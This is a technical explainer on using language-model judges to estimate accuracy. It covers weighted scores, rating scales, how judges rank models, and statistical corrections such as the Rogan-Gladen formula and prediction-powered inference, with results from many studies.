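| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.90 |
| Answer B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 4.21 |

For answer B, the sum is 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.30 + 1.00 + 2.75 = 4.21. If A is right and B is wrong, the weighted scores rank them correctly, even though the printed ratings tie.

The second method is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The third uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations just before the judge gives a rating. Only the probe needs training, on examples of better and worse responses.

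The researchers compared these methods with ordinary 1-to-10 ratings on ten benchmarks of paired responses, breaking ties at random. The table shows the average share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. Because the ordinary ratings get half credit for each tie on average, any improvement over them must come from information in the probabilities or activations.

| Judge | 1-to-10 rating | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
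|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighted scores improved three judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, could not follow the new prompts. Because the effect varies between judges, it is worth checking weighted scores on labeled answers before using them.

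Of the ten benchmarks, JudgeBench is the closest to a test of accuracy. Weighted scores beat ordinary ratings on it by 5 to 10 points for Phi-4, Llama and Selene, and the probability of "yes" beat ordinary ratings by 3 to 8 points for those three models and Qwen3. The best of these results is only 69%. In the paper's table, probes on Phi-4 and Qwen3 reach 88% to 90%, which is surprisingly high for small judges that do no step-by-step reasoning. That result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

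The methods helped less with single responses. On seven sets of reference ratings, weighted scores had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.64 for Phi-4, Llama and Selene, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for ordinary ratings. The probability of "yes" did worse, at 0.52 or 0.53, because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Such extreme values lower the correlation with a five-point rating, but they would matter much less for a gold label that is only right or wrong.

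In another test, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-Mini ranked the answers to each prompt. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking rose from 0.30 with ordinary ratings to 0.45 with weighted scores, and Selene's rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Qwen3's fell from 0.40 to −0.15.

Weighted scores break ties, but they don't lower the mean score to match accuracy. In the small example, both answers still score above 4. Girrbach and colleagues correctly argue that shifting and stretching the scores can fix this, but the right shift depends on how many answers are correct, which you can't know without gold labels.

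The judge also has to reply with a number immediately, so it can't first write out the reasoning it needs on GSM8K. A model's probabilities may show little uncertainty to begin with. Yu and colleagues found that their judges were nearly as confident in wrong labels as in right ones. On one test set, Gemma's average confidence when it called a passage relevant was 98.7% when it was right and 98.9% when it was wrong.

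### Is a scale of 0 to 5 better?

Another possible remedy is a different scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on all three scales. The set had 25 items from each of six benchmarks: STS-B (how similar two sentences are), ToxiGen (toxicity), MoralChoice (moral decisions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), SummEval (news summaries) and MT-Bench.

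They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is roughly:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means the raters give identical scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, ICC falls if a judge adds a point to every score. In the table, the two "raters" are the average of the twelve people and the average of the six models. The last column is the average difference between their scores, as a share of the 0-to-5 scale's length.

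| Benchmark | ICC, 0 to 5 | ICC, 0 to 10 | ICC, 0 to 100 | Distance, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 11.1% |

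The 0-to-5 scale came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but it led the 0-to-100 scale by only 0.013, a small difference for 150 items. The weak result for the 0-to-10 scale may come more from the human raters than from the models. The six models agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two, while agreement among the six male raters was 0.836, compared with about 0.90 on the other scales. The men's agreement with the models was 0.088 lower on the 0-to-10 scale than on the 0-to-5 scale, while the women's was only 0.026 lower.

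Reliability differed between objective and subjective tasks. On the 0-to-5 scale, the six models' average scores had a reliability of 0.96 or more on STS-B and ToxiGen, but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on SummEval. The models were also less consistent with themselves across the three scales on MT-Bench (0.74) than on ToxiGen (0.95).

On both SummEval and STS-B, the models' scores differed from the human scores by an average of about 10% of the scale, but the ICC was 0.582 on SummEval and 0.905 on STS-B. The low ICCs on subjective tasks reflect the range restriction described earlier rather than larger errors. When the items all get similar scores, even modest errors lower the ICC. Crowding can therefore make a judge look unreliable on one set of answers and reliable on another, even when its errors are the same size.

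Vaugrante and Hagendorff seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about scales. When their judges rated sentiment and toxicity, the two finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) had an average error of 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. But much of that difference comes from the misleading zero on the −3 to 3 scale and rounding on the 1-to-7 scale, both mentioned earlier.

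Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5. Their experiment changed the range without limiting precision, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff's mostly changed the precision. Li and colleagues also had people rate every item on each scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared all their judges with one set of human ratings. A scale of 0 to 5 with decimals is consistent with both results. Neither study used gold labels, so neither shows which scale best tracks accuracy.

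### Would a yes-or-no question do better?

When a gold label exists, the judge can check whether the answer matches it, as in the *SENECA* (2026) prompt. Most causes of crowding then have little effect, because style and length can't earn partial credit. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answer chose one label from a short list. It agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of the sampled answers, depending on the type of question.

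When most outputs get the top mark, "yes" verdicts are also easier to interpret than 5s. The share of "yes" verdicts is the accuracy according to the judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a way to correct it for the judge's errors.

The case for yes-or-no questions is weaker when the judge has no answer key. When Yu and colleagues asked their models simply whether each passage was relevant, the models wrongly accepted more passages than when they scored each one from 0 to 3 and only 2 and 3 counted as relevant. This is probably because the models could give doubtful passages a 1. A judge without a key may likewise need a middle option, or a yes-or-no question scored by the probability of "yes".

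*UQLM* (2025), a software package, has templates for judging whether an answer is correct in four formats: two options, three options, a five-point scale or any number from 0 to 1. An evaluator can find out which format best separates right from wrong answers for a particular judge by running all four on a few hundred labeled benchmark answers, including enough wrong ones.

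## Do judge scores rank models and prompts in the same order as accuracy?

A judge can misgrade many answers and still rank models or prompts in the right order. If it overstates the accuracy of each by 10 points, the order stays the same. If it accepts the same share of right answers from each, and the same smaller share of wrong ones, the gaps between scores shrink, but the more accurate model or prompt still tends to score higher. The order changes when the judge's errors favor the less accurate of two models or prompts by more than the true difference in their accuracy.

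### A judge from the same family

The agreement formula for a judge without a key can show how this happens. As before, the judge would get 80% of the questions right. It accepts a wrong answer only if it would have chosen the same one, which happens on a share s of the questions that the judge and the model both get wrong.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | s | Judged accuracy |
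|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.6 | 86% |
| Weaker, unrelated to the judge | 70% | 70% | 20% | 0.6 | 82% |
| Weaker, same family as the judge | 70% | 70% | 20% | 0.9 | 88% |

With s at 0.6 for both candidates, the judge's scores rank them correctly, but the gap is only 4 points instead of 20. If the weaker candidate is from the judge's model family, its score passes the stronger one's once its s exceeds 0.8, so it ranks first at an s of 0.9. Sharing a family with the judge helps a weak candidate more than a strong one, because the weak candidate and the judge are both wrong on more questions. If the stronger candidate were the one from the judge's family, raising its s to 0.9 would add only 3 points to its score.

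An s of 0.9 is high for two models that only have a company in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues, who found that judges on HELM tended to inflate the accuracy of weaker models, estimated the average effect of a shared company on HELM at about 2 points. But Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed, probably because one is based on the other. A company that uses its current model to judge the next version could likewise end up with a judge that shares many of the new model's mistakes.

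The judge's ranking can also differ from the accuracy ranking when no candidate comes from the judge's model family. In the earlier table for this judge, the candidate with 80% accuracy scored higher than the one with 90%. The judge's rankings are least reliable among candidates that are more accurate than the judge.

Even when judge scores rank candidates in the same order as accuracy, a smaller gap is harder to detect. If each candidate answers its own random set of questions, a 20-point gap in accuracy reaches twice its standard error with about 30 questions per candidate. The 4-point gap in judge scores needs about 670 per candidate to reach the same threshold.

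In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), language-model judges put every search ranker built on a language model above some "oracle" rankers that should have come first.

### Wrong scores and the right order on trivia

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared scores and rankings directly. It shares its main title with the 2026 paper on padded responses. Nine candidate models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short reference answers. The judges were given the reference answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect", and people marked the same answers.

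The study also tried two simple programs. One accepts a response if it contains a reference answer word for word, and the other accepts it only if the whole response matches one. The table shows the share of responses each method accepted.

| Candidate | People | Contains a reference | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 70.0% | 92.8% | 96.3% | 58.3% |
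| Llama 2 70B | 83.8% | 68.0% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 60.0% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 72.3% | 59.5% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 50.8% | 64.3% | 72.5% | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8% | 44.0% | 62.5% | 72.0% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 56.5% | 46.3% | 64.0% | 74.8% | 0.3% |
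| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0% | 39.0% | 57.0% | 69.0% | 24.0% |

The "contains" program understates every candidate's accuracy by 10 to 22 points but ranks only one pair of candidates in the wrong order. Llama 3 70B's scores are much closer to the human scores, but it ranks two pairs in the wrong order. The candidates in one of those pairs differ by only half a point, or two questions out of 400, so that mistake hardly matters. The paper reports a gap of up to 5 points between its best judges' scores and human scores, although Llama 3 70B's score for Llama 2 13B Chat is 7.5 points too high.

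Exact matching misranks models because its errors depend on how a model phrases its answers. Chat models tend to put the answer in a sentence, which exact matching marks as wrong. As a result, Llama 2 70B Chat ranks below the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Thakur and colleagues report an average rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.99 for the "contains" program, 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.67 for exact matching. The small differences among the top three mean little. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B ranked all nine candidates in the same order, and their correlations differ only because the study averaged over random subsets of six. Most pairs were also easy to order because the candidates' accuracy ranged from 56% to 92%.

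A judge that agrees well with people on single answers is not always the best for ranking models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the order of judges from best to worst differs substantially depending on whether they are tested on single answers or on ranking models.

### Changing the judge

Rewording the judge's prompt may change the scores more than the ranking. When Son and colleagues tried two other judge prompts on their research-level mathematics problems, the scores shifted, but the rankings of solutions correlated above 0.9 across prompts. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and a different judge may rank the solutions differently.

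In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models compare 4,000 pairs of responses from nine chatbots. A user of the website Chatbot Arena had already voted on each pair of responses. The nine chatbots form 36 pairs, and the last column shows how many of these chatbot pairs each judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters.

| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Pairs in the wrong order |
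|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

Han and Kim report these results as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau ranges from 0.17 for Luna to 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. A random order would get about 18 pairs wrong, so Luna's ranking is only slightly better than chance. Haiku and Flash-Lite also disagree with the voters on many single comparisons, but most of those disagreements cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

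More comparisons don't help when a judge's errors are systematic. Voters had a clear favorite in 23 of the chatbot pairs. With 25 comparisons per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked that favorite in 22 of them. Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23 at every sample size tested, up to 100 comparisons per pair. Compared with the voters, it strongly favored Anthropic's chatbots.

The votes record what users liked, so this study doesn't test whether the judges rank models by accuracy. Sonnet and Opus are larger than Haiku, and their judgments may have differed from the votes partly because they detected errors that the voters missed.

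### Japan's national school assessment

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o as a judge with human markers on questions from Japan's 2022 national assessment for ninth-grade students. Eleven models answered the questions. Two of the researchers marked the open-ended answers using the official marking conditions, and GPT-4o judged the same answers. The paper correlates the models' accuracy as marked by people with their accuracy as judged by GPT-4o.

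| Subject | Open-ended questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 0.899 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.600 |
| Japanese | 4 | about 0 |

In science, GPT-4o gave lower scores than the human markers, averaging 46% against their 56%, but ranked the models in roughly the same order. In mathematics, it reversed some large differences. The human markers gave GPT-5 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, while GPT-4o gave GPT-5 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%.

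Takami and colleagues give three likely reasons for the near-zero correlation in Japanese. There were only four questions, human markers scored nearly all the models close to 25%, and GPT-4o gave several models 0%. GPT-4o accepted at most one answer from each model, and none from GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that people rated highest. With so little variation in the scores, we can learn almost nothing from the correlation about how well GPT-4o marks Japanese.

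The other two correlations are also imprecise. With ten questions, each answer changes a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a single model can change the correlation considerably. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation in mathematics would be 0.72. The science result is encouraging, but these figures don't show that judges rank models better in science than in mathematics.

### Choosing the best of four answers

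Some systems generate several answers to a question and use a judge to pick one. The judge then has to rank answers to the same question, and its errors can't average out over many questions.

Landesberg tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores for the responses' quality, which many evaluators would consider acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

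recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best responses − average quality of random picks)

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

The overall correlation looks better than this because it mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. Here is an invented case with two answers, A and B, to each of three questions:

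| Question | True quality of A and B | Judge's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 |
| Medium | 6 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |

Across all six answers, the correlation is 0.92, but the judge scores the worse answer higher every time. The correlation is high only because the judge gives both answers on the easy question higher scores than both answers on the hard one.

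To separate the two effects, you can compute each question's average score and average quality. The correlation between these averages is the correlation across questions, which is 1 in this example. You can then subtract each question's averages from its individual scores and quality values. The correlation between the differences is the correlation within questions, which is −1 here and is the one that matters for choosing an answer.

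In Landesberg's data, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the reference scores within questions was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The judge used only about 20 different ratings and gave the same rating to both responses in two-thirds of the pairs that shared a prompt.

Landesberg suggests that overall correlation is often good enough for ranking whole models. This seems too generous if all the models answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers every model's average without changing their order. Averaging makes models easier to rank because even a weak ability to recognize the better answer adds up over thousands of questions, provided the judge has no systematic preference for one model.

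The mix of responses also affects the result. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

The study repeated the test on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 solutions labeled right or wrong. The correlation between judge scores and correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. These figures were closer together than in the earlier test because most of the variation in correctness was between solutions to the same problem. The judge's choices still achieved only 30% of the possible improvement over random choices. For example, if random choices were right 50% of the time and perfect choices 80%, the judge's choices would be right 59% of the time.

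Some judges do much better. On 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, and the correlation within questions rose from 0.23 to 0.70.

Asking the judge which of two responses is better can also help. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 scored 60% as ties when it rated each response separately but only 4% when it compared them directly, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in small tests where the judge compared every pair among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26% with separate ratings to 12% with comparisons, and GPT-5's also fell. Both methods are worth testing on the actual task before committing to the extra comparisons.

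### Choosing a prompt without gold labels

A judge can also help choose the best prompt for a task. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* does this without gold labels, then checks the result against them. In its main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B both answered the questions and judged the answers on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks.

The method repeatedly compares prompts in pairs. The two prompts produce answers to the same question, and the judge chooses one. If the answers differ, the judge is supposed to choose the correct one. If they are the same, it chooses the one with better reasoning, as in the logic puzzle described earlier. The judge doesn't score answers on a scale, and because both answers are to the same question, the question's difficulty can't favor either prompt.

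Testing every pair of prompts on every question would take a lot of computation, so the method concentrates on promising prompts whose results are still uncertain. It also generates new variants of the leading prompt. The winner is the prompt that beats the largest number of other prompts, where beating a prompt means winning more than half of the duels against it.

On separate test questions, the winning prompts were more accurate than four other label-free approaches in 13 of the 16 tasks. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One of the largest was on Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, where accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best approach.

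The method did worst where the judge was poor at recognizing the correct answer. In a separate test, the researchers took 20 prompts of known accuracy for each task and checked where the judge's top-ranked prompt placed in accuracy.

| Task | Llama chose the correct answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer | True rank of Llama's favorite prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking-7 | 89% | 98% | 2nd |
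| Web of Lies | 85% | 99% | 2nd to 3rd |
| Geometric | 59% | 87% | 6th to 8th |

The first two columns of percentages cover only questions that two prompts answered differently, so guessing would score 50%. On Geometric, choosing the prompt by its accuracy on labeled questions instead of the judge's verdicts raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 71.2%. Using Claude as the judge also led to better prompts.

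A judge that is right 59% of the time could still identify the better of two prompts if its errors were random. Suppose that when exactly one prompt gives the right answer, it is the better prompt 70% of the time. A perfect judge would pick the better prompt in 70% of these comparisons. The weak judge would pick it in 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 54%, so it would still rank the prompts correctly but would need many more comparisons to do so. If the judge tends to prefer one prompt's particular mistakes, it can rank the prompts in the wrong order, and more comparisons won't correct that.

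The researchers also compared pairwise verdicts with ratings from 1 to 5 on questions with written answers. Pairwise verdicts led to the better prompt in seven of eight cases. However, another judge rated the final results using a reference answer, so the comparison doesn't show which method would choose the more accurate prompt on a task such as AG News or GSM8K.

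## How can judge scores be turned into an estimate of accuracy?

To estimate accuracy from judge scores, an evaluator needs gold labels to measure the judge's errors. For example, the evaluator might label 100 of 10,000 answers by hand, compare those labels with the judge's verdicts, and use the comparison to correct the judge's result on all 10,000. One method estimates the judge's error rates separately for right and wrong answers, while another estimates the judge's average error and subtracts it from the result.

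### The correction formula

Let q1 be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q0 the share of wrong answers that it rejects (the sensitivity and specificity from earlier). Judged accuracy, p, consists of the right answers that the judge accepts plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

p = accuracy × q1 + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives:

p = accuracy × (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

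Solving for accuracy then gives the correction:

accuracy = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the earlier 100-answer example, where only a 5 counts as "correct", p is 0.84, q1 is 0.95 and q0 is 0.60. The formula gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80, which is the true accuracy. The match is guaranteed here because all three numbers come from the same 100 answers. In real use, q0 and q1 come from the small labeled set and p from the large unlabeled one.

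Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula also shows whether a judge's raw result is too high or too low. This judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when the candidate's accuracy is 0.40 / 0.45 = 89%. The raw result is too high for any candidate below that accuracy and too low for any candidate above it.

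### When q0 + q1 is close to 1

If q0 + q1 equals 1, the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. Judged accuracy is then the same for every candidate, and the formula divides by zero.

When q0 + q1 is just above 1, the formula works but magnifies errors in its inputs. An error of 1 point in p changes the estimate by 1 / (q0 + q1 − 1) points. That is 1.8 points for the judge in the example, 5 points if the sum is 1.2, and 20 if it is 1.05.

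Errors in q0 and q1 also affect the estimate. The example has only 20 wrong answers, of which the judge rejected 12. It could easily have rejected 10 or 14 by chance, and the estimate would then have been 76% or 83%.

### A confidence interval for the corrected figure

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a confidence interval to the formula. The interval covers uncertainty in both the judge's overall result and its measured error rates:

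variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − a)² × q0(1 − q0) / m0 + a² × q1(1 − q1) / m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here, a is the estimated accuracy, n is the number of answers the judge assessed, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labeled set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. To make the interval more reliable for small samples, the method first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind q0 and q1, and about two of each to the count behind p. It also shifts the center slightly.

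Suppose the 100 answers in the table are the labeled set, and the judge in the example assesses 10,000 answers and accepts 84% of them. The interval for accuracy then runs from 69% to 91%. The 100 gold labels alone, with 80 right answers, give a narrower interval of about 72% to 88%, so the evaluator would have been better off ignoring the judge. Having the judge assess more answers wouldn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labeled set.

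The paper recommends dividing the labels between wrong and right answers in this ratio:

m0 / m1 = (1 / p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

In the example, the ratio is 0.54, or about 35 wrong answers and 65 right ones instead of 20 and 80. The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, with perhaps 10 answers of each kind, to get rough values for q0 and q1. The better split reduces the standard error only from 5.3 to 5.0 points, and it can require many more labels. Wrong answers can't be identified before labeling, so finding 35 of them from a candidate with 80% accuracy takes about 175 labels.

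The judge saves labels only if it is quite good. When q0 and q1 are equal, the paper's condition for beating the gold labels alone works out as follows:

| Candidate's accuracy | q0 and q1 must both exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 96% |

None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test based on preferences.

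Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, checked this on MMLU-Pro with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers without the answer key, giving 56 judge-candidate pairs. Even with the best possible split of labels, the correction formula needed fewer labels than direct checking in only 6 pairs. The saving was largest when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the formula. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often as Sonnet. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images, the formula saved no labels for any pair.

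Choi and colleagues also tried a method that needs no judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each group, with sample sizes proportional to group sizes. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but the method only needs it to sort answers into groups with different accuracies.

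### Error rates that don't carry over

Measuring q0 and q1 once and reusing them for every later candidate would save a lot of work. According to the ICML paper, its estimate stays unbiased under "distribution shift", where the labeled answers and the new answers come from different sources. The conference slides for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* give the assumption behind this. The mix of right and wrong answers may change, but the judge's behavior must not change on either kind.

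If that holds, the formula works even when the new candidate's accuracy differs from that of the candidate whose answers were labeled. Suppose the labeled answers came from a candidate with 90% accuracy and the new candidate has 80%. The formula still gives 80%, because it uses only q0 and q1 from the labeled set. Subtracting the judge's average error would give 84.5%, because the judge's two kinds of error almost canceled out on the first candidate.

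However, the assumption often fails for a judge without the answer key, because its error rates change with the candidate, as an earlier section showed. The paper acknowledges that length, style or type of prompt could also change the rates. It suggests making the correction separately for each group, such as short answers and long answers, and then combining the results.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the resulting error for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. Mistral Large was one of the judges. In biology, q0 + q1 was 1.38 for Qwen's answers and 1.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The last method is a version of the average-error correction, described below.

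| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judged accuracy, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Formula, same error rates for both candidates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Average-error correction, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In biology, it put Gemma 33 points behind when Gemma was actually ahead, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate rates, the formula's interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. The average-error correction correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

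The mathematics result is more worrying because there was no clear warning. The measured difference in q0 + q1 between the candidates was small enough to be chance, but using shared rates still put Qwen confidently ahead when the two were almost tied.

An accuracy estimate above 100% is a sign that something is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 35 corrected figures for seven judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, and 30 of them are above 100%. They attribute this to applying error rates measured on the full benchmark to easier parts of it. But the figure for the full benchmark is also above 100% for five of the judges, so that can't be the whole explanation. They also put each judge's own accuracy into the formula instead of p, the share of answers that the judge accepted.

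### Correcting Likert scores directly

The second method, prediction-powered inference, works on Likert scores without a cut-off. The evaluator rescales each score to between 0 and 1, averages the scores over the large set, and adds the average difference between gold label and score in the labeled set:

estimated accuracy = average rescaled score in the large set + average of (gold label − rescaled score) in the labeled set

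Suppose the judge's average rescaled score over 10,000 answers is 93%, as in the example, and the evaluator labels 50 other answers from the same candidate:

| Score | Rescaled score | Labeled answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 44 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |

In the labeled set, 42 of 50 answers are right (84%), and the average rescaled score is 47.5 / 50 = 95%, so accuracy is 11 points below the average score. The average score in the large set is 93%, which gives an estimate of 93 − 11 = 82%. The labels alone would have given 84%. The estimate is lower because the labeled answers scored 2 points higher than the large set, which suggests that they were slightly better than usual.

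The method works even if the judge is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. If the labeled answers are a random sample of the answers being evaluated, the average difference between their labels and judge scores corrects the judge's bias, even if that bias varies from answer to answer. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

With 100 labels and a very large set of scores, the standard error in the running example would be 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the gold labels alone and 5.3 for the correction formula with a random labeled set. The correction formula does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and makes no use of how many labeled answers were right.

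Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference on yes-or-no verdicts is more precise than the formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version is even more precise. It gives the judge's scores less weight when they follow the gold labels poorly, and uses only the labels when the scores contain no information.

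They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 labeled comparisons per pair of models. The formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the basic version of prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for the tuned version. The usual calculation from the labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges in this test evidently added very little information.

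For ratings with several levels, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing each rating with the average gold label at that rating before applying the correction. In the 100-answer example, a 5 would become 90%, a 4 would become 40% and a 2 would become 0%. This helps when the steps between ratings are uneven, as they are here.

Removing the bias from a judge's scores doesn't make them informative. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judge scores with workers' ratings. Recalibration brought the average bias to nearly zero, but using a constant instead of the judge's scores did about as well. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so even a tuned correction could narrow the uncertainty by only about 4%.

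### How many gold labels can a judge save?

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) asked how much any correction of this kind could achieve. They first showed why some correction is necessary by ranking candidates on MMLU with GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key. The candidates included Claude Sonnet, the true answers, and two invented models made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones until its accuracy rose by 5 and 10 points. The resulting ranking was the exact reverse of the order by accuracy, with the true answers last. As in the earlier agreement example, correcting a mistake shared with the judge lowered a candidate's score.

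The ranking of ten leading models also changed a lot when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key. But the ranking hardly changed when Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, because random errors don't favor any particular model.

Gold labels can correct for shared mistakes, but the saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited verdicts, each gold label is worth at most this many labels without a judge:

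saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

In the 100-answer example, the judge's yes-or-no verdicts have a correlation of 0.60 with the labels, which gives a factor of 1.56. Using this judge with 100 labels therefore gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 156 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method based only on the labels and verdicts can beat tuned prediction-powered inference, so this limit applies to all such methods.

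Their main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's answers, then r² is at most one half. The saving factor is therefore at most 2, so the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

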